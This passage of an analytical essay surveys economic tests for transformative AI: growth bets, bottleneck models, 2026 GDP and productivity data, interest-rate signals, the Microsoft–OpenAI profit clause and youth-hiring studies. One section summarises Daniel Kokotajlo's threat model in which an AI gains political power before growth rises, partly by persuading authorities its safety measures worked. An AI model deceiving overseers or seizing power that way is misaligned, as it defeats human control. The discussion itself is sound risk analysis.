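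Barnett wins a bet with Caplan if world output in any year before 2043 exceeds its previous peak by 30 per cent. Barnett argues that an AI workforce could expand very quickly because people can copy software and build computers much faster than they can raise children. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones, and asks how output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to collect building permits. Barnett needs a rise of only 30 per cent to win, though Caplan's point about permits applies to that too.

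Caplan's second bet, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, covers disaster as well as abundance. Karnofsky, who introduced the term "transformative AI", was unsure whether dramatic change would be good or bad. He wins if world output by the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Growing fourfold in 20 years takes an average of 7.2 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent the economy would not quite double.

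| Test | What has to happen | Deadline | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella | The developed world grows at about 10% a year | none | – |
| MacAskill's side against Moll and Ho | US real GDP per person rises 15% above its previous peak within a year | end of 2033 | 20% |
| Barnett against Caplan | World output rises 30% above its previous yearly peak | start of 2043 | 20% |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | end of 2044 | 17% |

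Karnofsky also agreed to let Caplan be the judge. Caplan promised to count production that official figures might leave out, such as AI systems building things in outer space for their own purposes. This protects the bet if the statistics fail, but it depends on Caplan's honesty, and few opponents would accept such terms. Using the BEA's series would not require trusting a judge, but it would leave out production in space.

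### Why large gains may move GDP only a little

As in the earlier example of automated call centres, cutting the cost of a type of work raises output only once, by roughly the work's share of GDP times the proportion of the cost saved. If AI halved the cost of work that makes up 10 per cent of GDP, output would rise by about 5 per cent. Spread over ten years, that would add half a percentage point a year to growth.

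To raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, AI would have to halve the cost of a different 16 per cent of the economy every year. After about six years it would have covered the whole economy, including nursing and bricklaying, and would have to start halving costs again.

This rule works for small changes. When the change is large, whatever AI cannot speed up takes up a growing share of the economy, an effect that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates it with an economy that produces only essays and buildings. Each takes half of all working time, and people always want them in the same proportion. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster, work that used to take an hour takes 0.005 hours of writing and 0.5 hours of building, so the economy can produce 1.98 times as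 much. Writing then takes up only about 1 per cent of working time, so making it another hundred times faster would raise output by only about 1 per cent.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones gets much less than a doubling in an illustrative calculation that Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports. Even if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which Jones takes to be half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by only 19 per cent over decades. Much of the difference depends on what happens to the displaced workers. A standard formula gives 19 per cent if different kinds of work are very poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, which multiplies output by two to the power of a quarter) and the displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If they could all do the remaining work as well as the people and machines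 already doing it, output would at least double, as it does in the economy of essays and buildings. Some displaced workers could move into the remaining work, as when an accountant becomes an electrician, but probably not quickly.

Past growth fits this picture of weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026) split American growth by task and found that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Most of the benefit of automating a task therefore builds up over the following years, as the machines keep improving. This does not rule out very fast growth. In Jones's fastest scenario, where something like Moore's law applies everywhere, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows, and so expects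 growth of at least 30 per cent by then.

### The case for double digits

Bottlenecks matter only if something remains that AI cannot do, which is the starting point of *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay by the economist Tom Cunningham. The essay defines AGI as able to do every task that any person can, including physical tasks by means of robots, so AGI is simply more labour. Cunningham supposes that there are 100 million AI workers, each equal to a person, and that their number doubles every year, so the effective workforce of the United States roughly doubles too.

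According to the draft, GDP would then rise by a third a year at first, but the usual formula gives 59 per cent with Cunningham's weight of two-thirds for labour. Either figure is far above Nadella's threshold, and growth would speed up as the extra output paid for more machines.

Cunningham also argues that slow diffusion would delay explosive growth by a few years but not prevent it. Suppose potential output doubles every year and actual output closes only 3.5 per cent of the gap between them each year, which would be very slow adoption by historical standards. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and closing 3.5 per cent of the gap adds more than the whole original economy in one year. The argument depends on potential output doubling every year, which limits on land, energy and minerals would eventually stop.

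Epoch AI studied the question with GATE, a computer model of AI and the economy. *AI and explosive growth redux* concludes that AI speeds up growth more easily and Baumol's effect is weaker than Epoch AI's researchers had expected. They present this as a qualitative lesson, not a forecast.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call economic growth above 10 per cent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, and consider 4 to 5 per cent a much more reasonable baseline. They hold this view even though they believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They also accept that a growth explosion is possible in theory, since an ordinary textbook model produces one once machines can replace labour and labour stops being the bottleneck.

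Moll and Imas begin by asking how much richer we'll be in 15 years, because people who name a growth rate often haven't worked out what it implies. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7 per cent a year. One that grows by 16.6 per cent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. The predictions Moll and Imas have in mind include 10 to 15 per cent a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a suggestion by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas that the economy might double more than once in the 2030s.

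The second argument is that fast growth needs five conditions to hold at once. Automation has to be quick and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, rather than shifting to things that still need humans or scarce materials. Somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the value. And AI has to automate research well enough to make technology advance explosively.

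The assumption about spending seems to me the most important one, and Cunningham disputes it. For two centuries people have replaced local tailors with factory clothes and live musicians with recordings, and Cunningham expects this to continue. If that is right, a taste for human service will keep some people in work without holding back the rest of the economy. The other large disagreement is over dates. Cunningham asks what would happen if machines could do everything, while Moll and Imas ask what will happen by about 2040, when robots may still be bad at plumbing, so both views could be right.

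Moll's bet is also much more cautious than Moll's opinion. It pays out on fast growth only at 15 per cent, and anyone who considers even 10 per cent extremely unlikely should be happy to bet against 15 per cent at four to one. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economists' blog Marginal Revolution, describes the disagreement as genuine and sides with Moll.

### Three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute

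Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic sells AI models and has an interest in how people picture their effects. The paper models the economy as a very large number of task instances, such as one contract review, each done by either a person or a machine. Users of the model choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new tasks appear. The model then calculates GDP, wages and unemployment up to 2030. The paper does not assign probabilities to its three scenarios.

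| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| US GDP in 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Growth | less than half a point faster | about twice the normal rate | 15% a year |
| Workers' share of income (now 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Only the extreme scenario passes Nadella's test, and its growth rate is the one in Moll's bet. In it, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In all three scenarios, AI's effect on research raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030, because research still has physical bottlenecks. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably too low, since they leave out some of the ways better research speeds up automation. They also leave out robots.

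Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some of the economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. The institute also surveyed 10,980 American adults. Entering their median answers into the model gave a result close to the substantial scenario, and about a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme one.

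Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so an ordinary growth rate that year would be about as likely in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Anton Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities and adoption were moving, but separate economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

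### Growth at the end of 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 1.75 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), even though business spending on technology was rising at double-digit rates. The economist Jason Furman puts investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP.

Most of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP counts what a country produces, so when an American company buys a foreign-made server, statisticians add the purchase as investment and subtract it as an import. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to simulate the American economy without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. Furman assumes that three-quarters of this went on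 imports, which leaves about 0.3 per cent of GDP for American producers. The simulation gives roughly the same figure for the effect on total GDP. The accompanying stock market boom made shareholders richer and readier to spend, and in the simulation it and the data-centre spending together raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent. This is the effect on the level of GDP after more than two years, so the contribution to annual growth is smaller.

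Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) finds that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Furman adds that the boom came when the economy was already at full employment, with inflation above target. In those conditions interest rates rise, which reduces investment in housing and other areas sensitive to rates. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent of GDP since 2023–24.

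None of this is evidence about what AI can do. A country can build data centres for a technology that disappoints, and the building will still add to GDP. In Furman's model, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year if the boom and the share gains ended. The effect of *using* AI should appear in productivity, but the evidence for that is thin. Furman sees signs of a gain, which he calls "debatable and not large".

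Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade. He interprets this as the upward part of the J-curve, when firms begin to profit from earlier reorganisation, but wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. Productivity grew at the same pace in the late 1990s, but that growth slowed within a decade.

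Economists at the Federal Reserve are more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude, mostly from data up to June 2026, that AI has had a small effect on productivity and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most firms were using AI little or not at all. Nick Bloom and co-authors surveyed 6,000 executives, who also reported little effect on productivity over the previous three years, according to a Princeton (2026) summary. About 70 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. They expected a much larger effect on productivity over the next three years.

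I give more weight here to the Federal Reserve economists than to a single good year, though their data stop in the middle of 2026 and adoption is growing quickly. GDP figures can also overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its wider one. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that official figures include the huge spending on equipment, but companies often book the cost of training a model as a running expense, so it never appears as investment.

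No growth figure in the data comes close to 10 per cent. The labour economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 per cent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). That would be a very good decade for the United States, but it would not meet Nadella's test.

### Losing control before growth speeds up

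A growth test may come too late to help people who worry about AI escaping human control. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo says that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI, but they would result from different abilities and follow different delays, so Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect them at the same time.

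Speeding up the world economy requires doing a large share of everyone's work more cheaply than people do, and then building the factories. A single very clever system might be enough to gain political power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. It might take even less if a badly designed AI only had to persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Kokotajlo also raises the case behind Cotra's condition, in which governments keep the best systems off the market.

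Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth took off about 150 years later. Kokotajlo does not rely heavily on this case and grants that others might support the opposite conclusion.

The best argument that some growth should come before AI takes power is that there may be several ways for it to do so, but there are many more ways for it to be useful. Kokotajlo answers that growth would speed up visibly only after AI had automated perhaps 30 per cent of human tasks, and that a system able to do that much could probably also do whatever was needed to take over. I think the argument holds for commerce in general but not for GDP. Useful AI would show up early in the sales and share prices of the companies that make it, and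 Kokotajlo concedes that their market value is a significantly better indicator. But on the 30 per cent estimate, AI could do a great deal of useful work while GDP still grew at 2 or 3 per cent a year. Someone who waited for 10 per cent growth before taking precautions would be relying on the slowest of these indicators.

### Interest rates as an earlier signal

Investors are paid to look ahead, so their expectations might show up in prices years before the growth does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose watching long-term real interest rates, that is, rates after inflation. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save today and some reason to borrow. Someone who expects humanity to be extinct in ten years has no reason to save either. When many people save less, lenders can charge more. The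 textbook version is roughly:

real interest rate = impatience + (*θ* × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

*θ* measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Economists often set it near 1, which means that each extra point of expected growth adds a point to the interest rate. Suppose investors saw a 20 per cent chance that growth in some future year would be 15 per cent, and otherwise expected 2 per cent. Expected growth for that year would be 4.6 per cent, and the interest rate for it should be about two and a half points higher than normal. A 1 per cent risk of extinction in that year would add another point.

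Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and forecasters' surveys from 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to precede higher growth over the following 10 to 20 years. But there are only a few decades of data, the periods overlap, and none of the four countries grew at close to 30 per cent, the rate Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI. Share prices are a worse guide because fast growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, and either effect could be larger.

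Ten-year inflation-linked American bonds yielded about −1 per cent in late 2021 and about 2.4 per cent when the paper appeared in November 2023, then stayed around 2 per cent through 2025. By the formula, investors who were sure of even five years of 30 per cent growth within the decade would have demanded a yield of about 16 per cent. So bond investors were not expecting transformative AI soon, and the earlier rise in yields has an ordinary explanation, since central banks were fighting inflation.

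Bond traders may not have thought hard about AI, in which case bond prices carry little information about it. The formula also assumes that the people who save will share in the growth. A worker who expects to lose a job to AI while the owners of capital get rich has good reason to save more now and buy shares. If enough people did that, rates would rise less or even fall. Fear of extinction and hope of abundance would both push rates up, so a government could not tell from a sudden jump which was behind it.

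Since 2024, the data-centre boom has also made interest rates harder to interpret. Companies are borrowing and spending heavily in an economy with little spare capacity, which would raise rates even if every investor expected AI to disappoint. Comparing 10-year and 20-year bonds partly solves this problem, because it shows the rates investors demand for the second decade. A building boom should mostly affect rates over the next few years, whereas an expectation of explosive growth between 2036 and 2046 should raise the rates for those years.

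## The $100 billion profit test in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

Useful AI should raise its developers' sales and profits well before it speeds up a whole economy. Profit is also easier to track than most outcomes, because companies calculate it every quarter and auditors check the annual accounts. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used profit as a milestone for AGI in their contract, the only major contract known to tie AGI to a real-world outcome.

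Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received a commercial licence to its technology, but OpenAI offered to license only what it built before AGI. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft would have lost access to future models if OpenAI's board had declared AGI. Microsoft had no seat on that board. By early 2023 it had committed about $13 billion, and Nadella later testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

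The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, it repeats almost word for word the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In a dispute, a judge would have had to decide which work is economically valuable and how much of it counts as "most".

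A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit threshold. The companies had not disclosed that agreement, so the figure comes from journalists. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors, reported that the agreement would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

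### Where the number came from

OpenAI was then a "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns to protect the mission of the nonprofit that controlled it. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". According to GeekWire's reporting from the trial, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. Microsoft's own claim therefore probably made up most of the $100 billion.

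The threshold therefore measured what OpenAI owed its investors. Nobody seems to have derived it from a theory of what AGI could earn. Much like a condition on a loan, it let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI had systems good enough to pay it in full. That is sensible protection for an investor, whether or not it is a good test of intelligence.

A footnote in the same memo raised the return by 20 per cent a year from 2025. Four such increases would multiply it by about 2.07 (1.2⁴), taking $92 billion to about $191 billion. If the definition of AGI followed the cap, the profit required to meet it would double in four years even if the technology did not change.

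### "Able to generate" and "has generated"

Readers soon overlooked the word "ability". Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, for example, took the test to require $100 billion in actual profit, and assumed it had to be earned in a single year, though the reported wording requires neither.

If OpenAI had to have *earned* the money, an accountant could check whether it had met the test by adding up audited profits, but the answer would come very late. At the time of the report, OpenAI expected its first annual profit in 2029. Even at $20 billion a year from then on, the total would not reach $100 billion until the end of 2033, or later if earlier losses counted against it.

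A system could have the *ability* to earn the money long before it earned it, so testing for ability removes most of the lag. Cotra's definition of transformative AI has the same form, since it depends on the growth that systems would cause under certain conditions. But somebody has to forecast the profits, and the forecast depends on the price OpenAI charges, how soon rivals catch up and how many years count. Without a time limit, the test is much weaker than it sounds, because a product that earns $5 billion a year reaches $100 billion in 20 years, and plenty of ordinary products have done better than that.

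The two companies would have wanted different forecasts of when OpenAI would meet the profit test. An early declaration of AGI would have let OpenAI keep its newest models for itself or sell them through Microsoft's competitors, so Microsoft gained from every year of delay. OpenAI still had reasons for caution, because it ran its models on Microsoft's computers and needed Microsoft's money. The possibility of a declaration was therefore probably more useful to OpenAI in negotiations than an actual one would have been.

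A test based on earned profit would have given both companies other ways to influence the result. OpenAI could have brought profits forward by cutting research, or delayed them by spending more. Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's computing power and could have affected OpenAI's profits by changing what it charged.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What AGI would have ended for Microsoft |
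|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Access to later models |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's board | Access to later models |
| October 2025 | No definition in the announcement | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Exclusive rights, access to research methods, a share of OpenAI's revenue |
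| April 2026 | No test | Nobody | Nothing |

OpenAI announced the first change in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel now had to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI came first, which made the verdict much less important. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came sooner.

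The panel could reject a premature declaration, but nothing in the announcement allowed it to act if OpenAI failed to make one when it should have. OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare early, because a verified declaration would end its revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Microsoft now had a little less reason to resist, because it owned roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, so each dollar OpenAI kept instead of paying to Microsoft was worth about 27 cents to Microsoft as a shareholder.

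The same deal removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. If the test still referred to the maximum profits that early investors could claim, it no longer set a specific amount. In February 2026 the companies nevertheless said in a joint statement that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same.

Two months later the companies dropped the link to AGI. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* and a parallel statement from Microsoft both say that OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI pays 20 per cent of its revenue,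 according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and The Information put the cap at $38 billion.

The immediate cause of the change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. Trouble with the definition of AGI does not seem to have prompted the change. Still, the two companies had better information about OpenAI's systems than almost anyone else, and they replaced their test for AGI with calendar dates and a sum of money.

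### Profit as a sign of AGI

A company can make $100 billion in profit without transformative AI. The oil company Saudi Aramco made about $161 billion in 2022, enough to pass even a test that required the whole $100 billion in a single year. Apple would have narrowly missed, with a net profit of $99.8 billion for the year that ended in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Limiting the test to profits from AI systems would exclude oil and phones, but a company selling ordinary AI software could still pass if enough customers depended on it and had no alternative.

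Profit can also greatly understate the value of AI, because competition passes much of that value to customers. Suppose three companies each have a system that can do a piece of legal work for $2 of computing, and a lawyer charges $100 for it. If only one company had the system, it could charge $90 and keep $88. With three, competition would push the price towards $2. The AI does the same work in both cases, but in the second nearly all of the $98 saving goes to clients.

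Innovators usually keep only a small share of the value their innovations create. Nordhaus estimated the share at about 2.2 per cent in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). At that rate, $100 billion of profit would imply about $4.5 trillion of total benefit. AGI could transform the economy while competition kept its makers' returns modest, and a mediocre system could make its owner very rich if it had no competitors.

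Profit is easier to attribute to AI than economy-wide changes are, because a company knows which product brought in the money, while nobody can observe the same economy without AI. But profit reflects what customers paid for a product and is only a loose measure of what the product can do.

### OpenAI's accounts in 2026

OpenAI's recent figures show how much reported revenue depends on the accounting method. In late September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills put the figure at $50 billion. The higher number was an attempt to count sales the way Anthropic does, so that investors could compare the two companies, and the lower one did not reflect a loss of customers.

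OpenAI and Anthropic account differently for sales through cloud companies such as Amazon. Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. Anthropic's partners take about 16 per cent, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. On a $100 sale, Anthropic's method therefore gives revenue of $100 and an expense of $16, and the other method gives revenue of $84. Both comply with American accounting rules, and the profit before other costs is $84 either way. The choice of method would therefore affect a milestone based on revenue but not one based on profit.

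The $50 billion was a projection. Companies often calculate annualised revenue by multiplying one month's sales by 12. A fast-growing company's latest month is always above its recent average, so the projection holds up only if sales don't fall back. OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, an annual rate of $40 billion. At the end of November the annualised figure was still about $50 billion, 20 per cent below what OpenAI had hoped for, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

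Profit also depends on how it is measured. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, but fell from 150 to 109 per cent of revenue, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The adjusted figure excludes the shares OpenAI gives its staff, which cost another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With those included, the third-quarter loss was $13.5 billion.

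In the same quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, but such adjustments turned this into a profit of about $2.5 billion, an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent. A definition of AGI based on profit would have to specify which measure to use.

OpenAI's losses do not show that its systems are poor. A laboratory that expects its next model to be far more valuable has good reason to spend more than it earns, and price cuts helped bring OpenAI its third-quarter customers. But a laboratory with a weak business would also post large losses, so it is impossible to tell the two cases apart from the accounts alone.

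### Profit as a trigger for sharing

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) makes better use of profit by proposing that AI companies promise in advance to give away a significant part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. Companies would sign while such profits are still unlikely, when the promise costs them little.

The proposal measures profit against world output. In an illustrative schedule, a firm owes nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, and the rate rises in steps above that to as much as half. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so payments would begin at profits of about $120 billion a year. A firm that earned the full $100 billion in the Microsoft–OpenAI test in a single year would fall just short of that threshold. Profits of 1 per cent of world output would be about $1.2 trillion, more than seven times what Aramco made in 2022.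 The threshold rises with world output, so inflation alone cannot push a firm past it.

The flaws in profit as a test for AGI matter much less when profit is used to trigger a payment that shares a windfall. If a company earned $2 trillion from something short of AGI, there would still be $2 trillion to share. If competition passed the gains to customers, there would be no windfall, but the public would already benefit from lower prices. A delay between developing AGI and profiting from it doesn't matter either, because the payment falls due when the money arrives.

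A company close to a profit threshold could still manipulate the result by moving profits into a subsidiary or spending them before the end of the year. A clause like this would need strict rules about which profits count, but the parties would not have to agree on whether anyone had built AGI.

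## Jobs and wages in occupations exposed to AI

OpenAI, Karnofsky and Nilsson all judged advanced AI at least partly by the paid work it could do, so employment is a more natural test of AGI than profit.

In theory, though, AGI need not cause mass unemployment. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AGI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. As computing power grows, a person's wage settles at the cost of the computing that would do the same work. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, which can happen without wages falling because output grows faster than wages. People may still have jobs doing work that growth does not depend on. Employment could therefore stay normal, so in this model a collapsing labour share is a better sign of AGI.

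No country is near that point. For now, economists look for smaller differences between occupations.

### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

Economists begin by scoring each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Many American studies use scores by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who took the tasks listed for each occupation in a government database and asked whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. In their middle measure, a task counts fully if the model could do this by itself and half if it would need extra software. Translators score high and roofers close to zero.

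Economists then compare the more and less exposed occupations before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Here is an invented example:

| Workers | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed jobs | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Young, less exposed jobs | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
| Experienced, exposed jobs | 5,000 | 5,400 | +8% |
| Experienced, less exposed jobs | 5,000 | 5,500 | +10% |

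Young people's employment in exposed jobs is 900. It would have been 1,200 if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere, so the shortfall is 25 per cent. Among experienced workers the shortfall is about 2 per cent. This difference makes it less likely that a fall in demand for what the exposed occupations produce was the cause, because that should have reduced employment in both age groups.

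Several things could still produce the same table without AI:

- **Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Technology firms, which employ many exposed workers, are sensitive to them, and a firm short of money usually stops hiring beginners before it dismisses anyone.
- **A hiring boom.** Suppose 100 of the 1,000 young people in exposed jobs were hired in a pandemic rush that could not last. The normal starting figure would be 900, employment in these jobs would not have fallen at all, and the shortfall would be 17 per cent.
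- **Remote work.** Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research finding that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. The jobs people can do from home are often the ones a language model can help with.

The comparison can also overstate or hide a real effect. If 50 of the young people in less exposed jobs are there only because they could not find exposed work, each of them lowers the exposed figure by one and raises the less exposed figure by one. Without those moves, the figures would be 950 and 1,150 and the shortfall 17 per cent, although the same number of young people would have jobs. If AI instead makes employers cautious about hiring anyone, both figures fall together and the comparison does not show the effect.

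### The American payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, applied this method to records from ADP, which runs the payrolls of many American firms. They followed the same firms, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people full-time, every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three, compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

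The gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young people left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it.

The 19 per cent figure also applies to a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and just over half of them were in the two most exposed groups, so the missing jobs come to roughly 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

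Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested rival explanations for the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, which is 18 percentage points for young workers. Adjusting for interest rates leaves the gap at 18 points, adjusting for remote work lowers it to 15, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation lowers it to 9. With all three adjustments, the gap is 8 points and the margin of error includes zero.

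The education result is the biggest weakness in the argument that AI is hurting workers in exposed jobs. Those jobs are mostly graduate jobs, so the figures may reflect a graduate job market that is poor for other reasons. But AI may also be doing the kind of work that a degree prepares people for, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of the effect it was meant to isolate.

A different exposure score, based on how people use AI, supports the second reading. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by task and separates those in which users hand a task to the model from those in which they work on it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, while occupations with the most collaborative use had some of the fastest growth. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern.

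ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical American firms, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The more and less exposed occupations also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, but had roughly returned to their earlier relative positions by November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effects. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites similar findings on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on November 30 of that year, so any decline that began earlier must have had another cause.

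### Permanent hiring in France

*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), a Banque de France study with the business school HEC, counted new permanent contracts instead of people employed. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the study combined official records of hires and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of firms' use of AI. A language model scored each occupation on how well AI could do its tasks, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact they need.

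Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. This 20.8-point gap narrows with age. Among the young, it amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. But permanent contracts also ended 23 per cent less often in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent less often in the least exposed. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

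The two sets of figures are consistent. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young employees, and each year 200 join and 200 leave. If hires fall by 28 per cent and departures by 23 per cent, 144 people join and 154 leave. Headcount falls by only 10, or 1 per cent, so employment figures would barely show the drop in hiring, though it is severe for someone looking for a first job.

The American and French studies both have, by coincidence, a gap of about 21 percentage points (−11 against +10, and −28 against −7.5). The American gap is a much bigger change because it is in how many people have jobs, and a gap in headcount builds up over years of hiring. The French gap is in how many contracts firms sign, which can open in months.

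### Canada's general hiring slump

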